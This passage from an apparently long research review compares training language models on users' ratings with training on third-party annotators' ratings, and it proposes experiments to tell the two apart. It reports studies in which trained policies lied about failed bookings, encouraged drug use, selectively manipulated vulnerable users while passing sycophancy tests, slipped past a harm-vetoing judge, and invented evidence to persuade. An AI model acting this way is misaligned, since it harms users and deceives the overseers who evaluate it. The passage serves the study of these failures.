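| Consistency of the chatbot | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of the chatbot's style to the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | – |
| Engagingness | – | 0.14 |

Only the 0.35 is statistically significant. Participants who thought the chatbot wrote like them also tended to like the conversation, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67. Third-party annotators' ratings of similarity hardly predicted what participants liked. People who enjoy a conversation may then see more of themselves in the chatbot.

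In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally, the chatbot was casual, and the user gradually became more casual too. The third-party annotators rated the similarity of their styles 4, 4 and 5, while the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the annotators noticed how alike the two sounded by the end, while the user remembered having to adjust.

### How far outsiders agree with each other

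If third-party annotators' ratings were mostly noise, they would match participants' ratings poorly even if the two groups didn't otherwise differ. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) measured how noisy such ratings are. It used ratings from 117 crowdworkers, who judged 200 written conversations about films on 18 qualities from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. The study compares the crowdworkers only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they judged that person's view correctly.

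A rating's reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between conversations and not from differences between raters or from chance. If $k$ outsiders rate each conversation, the reliability of their average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Müller and colleagues found that third-party ratings of satisfaction had a reliability of 0.30 for one annotator and 0.69 for the average of about five. For ratings of how human the recommender seemed, the reliabilities were 0.12 and 0.41. Ratings of most of the 18 qualities were also positively correlated, which suggests that the annotators formed one general impression and applied it to nearly every question.

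Guessing which of two systems a user would prefer may be even harder. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which system the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They made the same choice only 47% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.19.

We can use reliability to estimate how much of the gap between outsiders' and participants' ratings is noise. In the standard theory of measurement, a rating with reliability $\rho_k$ can't correlate above $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ with anything else, except by chance in a small sample. In the robot study, the three researchers' average rating had a reliability of 0.73, so the limit was about 0.85, far above the observed correlation of 0.36. But with only 25 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between zero and about 0.65.

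The outsiders in the chatbot study agreed with each other much less. Their agreement on how much the user liked the conversation was 0.20 for emotional experiences and 0.11 for encyclopedia topics. If we treat these figures as the reliability of one rater, the highest possible correlations between the average of three outsiders' ratings and the participants' ratings are about 0.65 and 0.52. The observed correlations were 0.14 and 0.35. Noise in the outsiders' ratings could therefore explain a good part of the gap for encyclopedia topics, but less of it for emotional experiences. Participants' ratings are noisy too, which lowers the limits further, but none of these studies measured by how much.

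### What users' complaints revealed

Users sometimes point out a fault that an outsider has missed. We saw earlier that model judges often failed to prefer a corrected response when only the revision based on a real user's complaint had fixed the problem. With real complaints it is hard to be sure what was wrong and whether a revision fixed it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they planted the errors themselves:

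1. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3.
2. A language model inserted one error into each answer. It reversed a cause and its effect, left out an essential detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete all accounts. With four types of error, this produced 2,000 faulty answers.
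3. The same model wrote a short complaint, of the kind a user might type, that explained how to fix the error.
4. A model revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers did this with Gemini 3 Flash, which had also inserted the errors, and again with Qwen3-8B.
5. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

When revising, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 80.8% with it and 49.2% without it. Even when the complaint was only that the answer was wrong, the smaller model's rate rose to 59.5%.

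In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error only when it had the complaint. The judge preferred the corrected version in just 54.6% of these cases. For Qwen3-8B, there were 574 such cases, and the judge preferred the corrected version in 80.9% of them.

The judge could recognize the errors when the answers were otherwise almost identical, choosing the original over the faulty version at least 96% of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways. Those made without a complaint contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the stylistic improvements seem to have influenced the judge.

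Judges also seem more likely to miss errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time about errors it had fixed without help, and 72.2% of the time about errors it had fixed only when given the complaint.

These complaints were accurate because the model that wrote them had planted the errors. Real users may not notice an error, and someone who has been misled won't complain about it. The results also concern written complaints, and a thumbs-down would at best show that something is wrong.

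For the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded complaints that depended on knowledge only the user had. They dropped any complaint that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request for a pasta recipe followed by the remark that it should be vegan. This removed about half of the complaints. A more capable or careful outsider could presumably have found most of the remaining problems in the text.

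In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, a language model plays the user and knows the user's full need, which the outside raters don't. Its satisfaction ratings separated successful from failed results better than those of a model judging from outside. Two human annotators, who also didn't know the original task, agreed more with the outside model than with the simulated user. Agreement with the annotators was therefore a poor indicator of which ratings were more accurate.

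### Thumbs-up ratings of flagged Claude conversations

In these examples the user knows more than the outsider, but the Claude ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the outsider can also be the better judge. A model classified each rated interaction by whether it could distort the user's beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgments, or lead them to hand over personal decisions and actions. The researchers then compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up in flagged conversations with the share in the whole sample.

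For all three kinds of risk, conversations flagged as moderate or severe had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. This held in every subject area, so it doesn't come merely from flagged conversations being about subjects that get more thumbs-up.

When the harm had visibly happened, the share of thumbs-up was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average if they had acted against their own values or made moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Users can mark a conversation down only for a harm they have noticed, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs of these last two harms often include regret, as when someone sends a message the assistant has written and then says "it wasn't me".

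Pressing a thumbs button is optional, which makes the comparison less certain. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, and 10% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones press a button. About 67% of the thumbs are then up. If the rate for satisfied users doubles to 20% after an emotional conversation, the share rises to 80%, although still only half of the users are satisfied. The researchers also warn that the people who give ratings may differ from other users and may have changed during the study.

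A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the flagged part. The data show that users didn't generally dislike the flagged conversations, but not that they gave a thumbs-up because of the risky parts.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a fixed evaluator, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. Claude wrote 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and the researchers picked the ones that the reward model scored highest. Picking from more responses didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. Selecting by this reward model therefore didn't favor such answers, as users' thumbs ratings suggest users do, but it did little to filter them out either.

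### Private knowledge or changed judgment

Participants may disagree with outsiders because they know things that the record leaves out, such as what they wanted and whether the advice worked. They may also disagree because the conversation changed how they judge it. To separate the two, let $m$ be the participant's actual state when rating, and let $\tilde m$ be the state of a hypothetical participant who has the same goals and knows how things turned out, but whose judgment the conversation didn't change. If $g$ is the participant's rating and $f$ the outsider's, then

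$$g(\tau, m) - f(\tau) = \underbrace{g(\tau, \tilde m) - f(\tau)}_{\text{private knowledge}} + \underbrace{g(\tau, m) - g(\tau, \tilde m)}_{\text{changed judgment}}$$

Suppose a participant rates a conversation about a quarrel with a friend 5 and an outsider rates it 3. Two explanations fit these ratings. The friend may have behaved badly in ways the participant never mentioned, so the assistant's support was fair. The hypothetical participant would then also give a 5, and the whole difference would come from private knowledge. Alternatively, the assistant may have talked the participant into feeling blameless, in which case the hypothetical participant would give a 3.

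The direction of the disagreement doesn't show its cause either. The search users who gave lower grades than the outsiders may have known that the answers didn't meet their needs, or the slow replies may have put them in a bad mood. The first term also includes anything else participants bring to their ratings, such as a tendency to rate generously or prior expectations. Collecting more pairs of ratings would measure the total difference more precisely but wouldn't separate these causes.

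An experiment could divide it by giving outsiders some of the missing knowledge and by checking whether the participants' standards had moved:

1. Before the chat, participants write down what they want and what would count as success. They also rate a few sample conversations between other people and an assistant. (They can't rate their own conversation yet, but they can show how they judge.)
2. Randomly chosen participants discuss their problem with the assistant. The others spend the same time reading about a neutral subject.
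3. Immediately afterwards, those who chatted rate their conversation, and everyone rates the samples again.
4. Six months later, when the results of the advice are known as far as possible, participants reread and rate their conversation and rate the samples once more.
5. Outsiders, also assigned at random, rate each conversation from the record alone, from the record and the participant's note, or from both of these and a report of what happened.

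The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Comparison | If private knowledge explains the gap | If changed judgment explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with and without the note and the report | Extra information brings them closer to participants | Extra information makes little difference |
| Sample conversations, before and after the chat | Ratings move no more than in the reading group | Ratings may move more than in the reading group |
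| Own conversation, right after and six months later | Ratings change only if the results are a surprise | Ratings drift back if the change wears off |

Suppose participants rate their conversations 4.4 on average. Outsiders rate them 3.4 when they see only the record, 3.9 when they also see the note, and 4.0 when they see everything. Information then accounts for 0.6 of the 1.0 difference. If participants also rate flattering sample conversations more highly than they did before, and the reading group doesn't, a change in participants' judgment could plausibly explain some of the remaining 0.4.

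The participants have to write their notes before the chat. If they wrote them afterwards, a belief the assistant had planted would look to the outsiders like the participant's own knowledge. A report of the results needs a similar precaution and should rest on something checkable where possible, such as a receipt or a test score.

The late rating is useful mainly in combination with the other measurements. It can reveal a false belief, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. But if someone's values have changed lastingly, their rating will look as stable as one based on private knowledge. The samples could reveal such a change if they resemble the participant's own conversation closely enough.

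The experiment also couldn't show whether a change in judgment was an improvement. For example, a student who has just understood a proof may give a lower rating to a sample lesson that seemed fine an hour earlier, and the later judgment is presumably better.

### What developers lose by using outsiders

Replacing participants' ratings with those of third-party annotators removes the direct incentive to change the user, though the user's replies can still bring it back indirectly. It also loses what only the participant knows. The weak correlations above may overstate this loss, because training responds to the average reward for a kind of message rather than to each person's rating.

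Suppose some users prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, and nothing in the conversation shows which kind of user is asking. A third-party annotator will often disagree with individual users. But the policy can't tell the users apart either, so the best it can do is give the answer that users would rate highest on average. If annotators correctly estimate the average user rating for each answer, training on their scores leads to the same answer as training on the users' ratings.

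The loss is serious when outsiders consistently overrate or underrate the same kinds of answers. If users give short answers 3.0 on average and detailed ones 4.0, while outsiders give both 3.5, training on the outsiders' scores doesn't favor the detailed answers. The search study may show such a bias, since short answers were the most common reason users gave for grading far below the outsiders. The judge that preferred polished revisions with errors still in them is another example, since a policy trained on its scores would learn to polish its answers.

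The conversation can also bias participants' ratings in the same direction. If flattery raises most people's ratings, averaging over a million users won't remove the effect. Which bias is worse depends on the task. People usually know better than an outsider whether a recipe suited them or a program did what they needed. They are less able to judge whether advice about a quarrel was impartial. Outsiders with relevant training may judge this better, but training doesn't guarantee it. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by language models, found that even expert annotators struggled to agree on how far a response endorsed the user (agreement was 0.40 on the usual scale).

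Developers can give third-party annotators some of the participant's knowledge by showing them the note the participant wrote before the chat, which the policy can't influence. But annotators can't tell from the note whether the help worked. To find out, someone has to check the result or ask the participant, whose answer the policy could have influenced during the conversation.

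## Training on simulated users' ratings, with and without a third-party veto

Since participants and outsiders each miss things, a developer might train on users' ratings and have a third party remove conversations that users shouldn't have liked. Williams and colleagues tested training on users' ratings with and without this veto. They simulated all the users with language models, so they could decide how each user would respond to flattery, lies and bad advice.

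### Four kinds of conversation

The study has four environments, with about 128,000 opening situations in total:

- **Therapy-talk.** A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and the chatbot replies once.
- **Booking-assistance.** A user wants to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
- **Action-advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. After the chatbot's advice they decide, and then tell the chatbot how it went.
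- **Political-questions.** A user asks about a political subject in a way that hints at their own views, and the chatbot replies once.

Conversations in booking-assistance and action-advice had two turns. A language model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10, following instructions that described the user. The booking instructions described a user who doesn't like errors. The rater was the small open model Llama-3-8B, except in action-advice, where it was GPT-4o-mini.

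Training went in rounds:

1. The policy holds conversations that start from new opening situations.
2. The simulated user rates each reply, and the average is the conversation's score.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest scores count as thumbs-up, and the lowest sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, makes replies like the first group's more likely and replies like the second group's less likely.
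5. The updated policy starts the next round.

A label applies to every reply in its conversation, so the first reply in a two-turn conversation gets credit for a high rating of the second.

The main policy was also Llama-3-8B, in a version Meta had already trained for safety. Before the experiment, it almost always behaved well, with some lapses in action-advice. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four environments and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, the trained policy helped a pharmacist with a lottery habit plan to sell medication from work and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

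### Changing users and catering to them

The four results look alike, but the policy earned its ratings in different ways:

| Environment | What the trained policy does | Why the rating rises | Does the rating depend on a change in the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Encourages the temptation | The user already wanted approval | No |
| Political-questions | Agrees with extreme views | The user already held them | No |
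| Booking-assistance | Reports a booking that failed | The user believes it | Yes, in a belief |
| Action-advice | Leaves out the risks | The user goes ahead and enjoys it | Yes, in an action and a mood |

In therapy-talk and political-questions, training selected replies that suited a disposition the user had from the start. Encouragement might well push a real person into gambling, but the policy would get the same reward if the person ignored it. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" instead of feedback tampering because they think the policy mostly exploits existing faults in users' judgment rather than changing how they judge.

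The false booking changes what the user believes, but every user in that environment had the same rating instructions, so the score was in effect a function of the text the user could see. A third-party annotator with the same text would probably have liked the false confirmation too. Access to the tool's error message would have exposed it, as in the software-installation example of Lang and colleagues. The assistant was also told in its instructions that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, which may have made it easier for the assistant to discover lying as a strategy.

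Action-advice is the only environment that rewards a message for what the user later does and feels. After the user read the advice, a separate model estimated the probability that they would go ahead with the action, and the simulation sampled whether they did from that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their next rating. The chatbot learned to make users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to turn out so pleasantly. The simulated user also told the chatbot about the good experience, which might have swayed a third party reading the conversation.

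So none of the environments clearly contains a rating that rises because of a change the conversation doesn't show, which is the case where the two kinds of reward differ most.

### Finding the vulnerable two percent

In the first experiments, harmful replies could win over every user. That is plausible for hidden booking errors, but not for therapy. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rated encouragement highly, and others who wanted the chatbot to help them resist. The policy also received notes about each user, supposedly from earlier sessions. For gameable users, the notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

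Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful plans. In a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll, one of the study's two lead authors, said the policy treated the other 98% appropriately, or about as it had before training.

A small calculation shows why the notes matter. Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If $p$ is the probability that the user is gameable, encouragement pays when

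$$9p + 2(1-p) > 3p + 8(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above one half. If the policy knows nothing about the user and 2% are gameable, encouragement earns 2.14 on average and honest advice earns 7.90. By Bayes' rule, a detail in the notes lifts $p$ above one half if it is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. A description such as "gullible" easily meets that condition if the other users' notes never contain it.

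The policy can also learn to identify gameable users from a detail unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red things and the others liked blue ones, and the policy learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, possibly because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful.

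In another version, half the users were gameable, but both groups began with identical opening situations, so the policy could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The simulation had fixed in advance whether each user was gameable, and the policy's messages revealed it, much as an assistant's questions reveal a user's hidden goal.

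This is also why Williams and colleagues think annotators are harder to target than users. The policy usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. In the calculation, $p$ stays at 2% and honest advice scores higher. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, like the crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues, are an exception because their messages reveal something about them. The earlier experiments on misleading paid evaluators suggest that a policy needs no such information to exploit a weakness that everyone shares.

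Selective harm is hard to detect with general tests. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the policy trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The test questions contain nothing that marks a user as gameable.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy policy to reason in writing before it replied, which it hadn't done during training. With a gameable user addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote that it should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. More often, it wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, the policy was given notes that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user, and it still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies. Such reasoning may be a justification for a reply that training had already made likely, so it is weak evidence that the policy intended to manipulate anyone.

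### Adding the veto

It should be obvious to an outsider that a chatbot shouldn't recommend methamphetamine, whatever rating the user gives. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each update and veto the harmful ones. They tried four versions:

- a short prompt asking whether the chatbot's replies were harmful
- a prompt with a long list of principles, covering matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice
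- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the short prompt again, but with vetoed conversations added to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarded

The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and using the harm score and the thumbs-down examples together didn't combine their advantages. Carroll reports that harm fell somewhat in therapy-talk, only slightly in booking-assistance, and not drastically elsewhere.

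With the veto, the booking-assistance policy still manipulated users, but it talked them out of booking instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. When one user wanted tickets for an international film festival, it said that subtitles can be tiring over several films and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the booking tool's error. A user who loses interest in the festival may never learn that the tool failed, whereas one with a false confirmation eventually finds out that there is no booking.

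A veto removes some replies, but the user's ratings still rank the rest. Suppose a user would rate an admission of the error 3, a discouraging remark 6 and a false confirmation 9. If a third party vetoes the false confirmation, the discouraging remark becomes the highest-rated reply left. A third party who scored all three replies could put the admission first, but one who can only pass or reject them can't express that preference.

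The judge let discouraging remarks through even though it could see the error message. Its instructions also said that users couldn't see such messages and gave hiding an error as an example of deception. In both booking-assistance and action-advice, problematic behavior was still common among the conversations that passed.

The judge did better in therapy-talk and political-questions, where the conversations that passed were much less harmful than the policy's average output. Yet the policy kept producing replies that the judge would have vetoed. Apparently it learned from borderline cases that more encouragement earns higher ratings, and became more encouraging than any example it had trained on. Discarding a bad conversation also doesn't make similar ones less likely, which is presumably why the researchers tried using the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples.

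Mixing ordinary safety data into the training also did little to prevent manipulation, even when it made up 75% of the examples. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward manipulation after each form of it is removed.

### Later tests with ratings and judges

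The study used small models from 2024 and very short conversations. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two turns. They did not train a matching policy on a third party's scores alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from using users' ratings in particular.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. GPT-4o-mini played users who talked to a therapy chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B and then rated its replies. The researchers varied the share of "biased" users, who roughly correspond to gameable ones. They trained the chatbot either to imitate the 10,000 highest-rated conversations or, with KTO, to favor these over the 10,000 lowest-rated. They then measured how often it was deceptive on a test unrelated to therapy.

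| Share of biased users | Deception after imitation | Deception after KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

The rate was 26.9% before training. I don't think the table supports Hu and colleagues' claim that 10% biased users are enough to make the model more deceptive. Judging from the percentages, the test probably had about 180 questions, so the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% is only about four more deceptive answers. The increase with 50% or 100% biased users after imitation is more convincing. The experiment supports the idea that users' dispositions can affect a model's honesty elsewhere, but it didn't test whether the chatbot singled out the biased users.

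A newer study comes closer to comparing training with and without a third party. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials. Another language model played a juror and reported the probability that it would convict, from $\mu_0$ before the first of three turns to $\mu_3$ after the last. A model also checked each conversation for eleven forbidden strategies, such as inventing evidence or making threats. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

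$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - \lambda \sum_k x_k$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the prosecutor used strategy $k$ and 0 otherwise.

With $\lambda = 0$, the reward depends only on the change in the juror's belief. Against a juror whose belief started at 0.1, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Some of these may not have been deliberate lies, since the models also got worse at recognizing invented claims when asked about them.

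With $\lambda = 0.3$ and a list of permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, training cut the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. Persuasion rose by less, 27.3% and 26.0% respectively. Models trained with the list but without the penalty soon returned to the forbidden strategies, even when their written reasoning referred to the rules.

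This penalty is stronger than a veto because a forbidden strategy lowers the reward directly. Using one raises the total reward only if it moves the juror by more than 0.3. But $x_k$ records only whether a strategy occurs, so once the prosecutor has invented one piece of evidence, inventing five more adds no penalty. That may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The same model also played the juror and checked the strategies, so an argument that led to an error in one role might do so in the other. Wei and colleagues didn't train a prosecutor on the checker's verdict alone for comparison either.

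The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is better controlled, but it varied what the simulated customers knew when they gave feedback, not who gave the feedback.

### An experiment that varies only the rater

To isolate the source of the rating, an experiment would train several copies of one policy with the same users, opening situations, number of conversations and training method. The simulated users would need an explicit goal, beliefs and mood, as in the emotion simulator described earlier, and some changes in mood or belief shouldn't show in their replies. One language model would then give all the ratings, with different information in each version:

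| Rater | Information besides the transcript |
|---|---|
| Participant | The user's goal, and their beliefs and mood at the end |
| Unchanged participant | The user's goal, and their beliefs and mood at the start |
| Informed outsider | The user's goal |
| Outsider | None |

A simulation can keep a copy of the user's starting state and use it for the rating, which isn't possible with real people. If the policy trained on the participant's ratings changes users more than the policy trained on the copy's ratings, the difference comes from rewarding the change. If both policies encourage gambling equally in users who already wanted approval, they are catering to those users. Comparing the two outsiders would show how much depends on knowing what the user wanted. A fifth version could add an outsider's veto to the participant's ratings.

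If training uses only the top and bottom sixteenth of conversations, differences in raters' generosity don't matter, because only the ranking counts. But the model learns less from a less consistent rater, so the researchers would have to make the raters about equally consistent, for instance by averaging several scores from the noisier ones. Users' replies could still influence the outside raters, so the researchers should also run each version with the replies hidden from the rater.

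Researchers should judge the result from the simulation's records, not from any of the raters' scores. The simulation records what each user believed and felt before and after the conversation, and whether a booking really went through. Researchers could use these records to measure false beliefs and changes in mood, and compare them with the same measurements when the untrained policy talks to the same users.

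Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly deploying and retraining their own models on real users would be expensive and might be unethical. A version with real people would need a task with low stakes and a checkable answer, such as the shopping task of Liang and colleagues, where participants could learn the truth before they leave. The participant and an outsider would each rate every conversation, and the researchers would train one policy on the participants' ratings and another on the outsiders' ratings over several rounds. New participants would then be randomly assigned to shop with one of the two policies, without knowing which.
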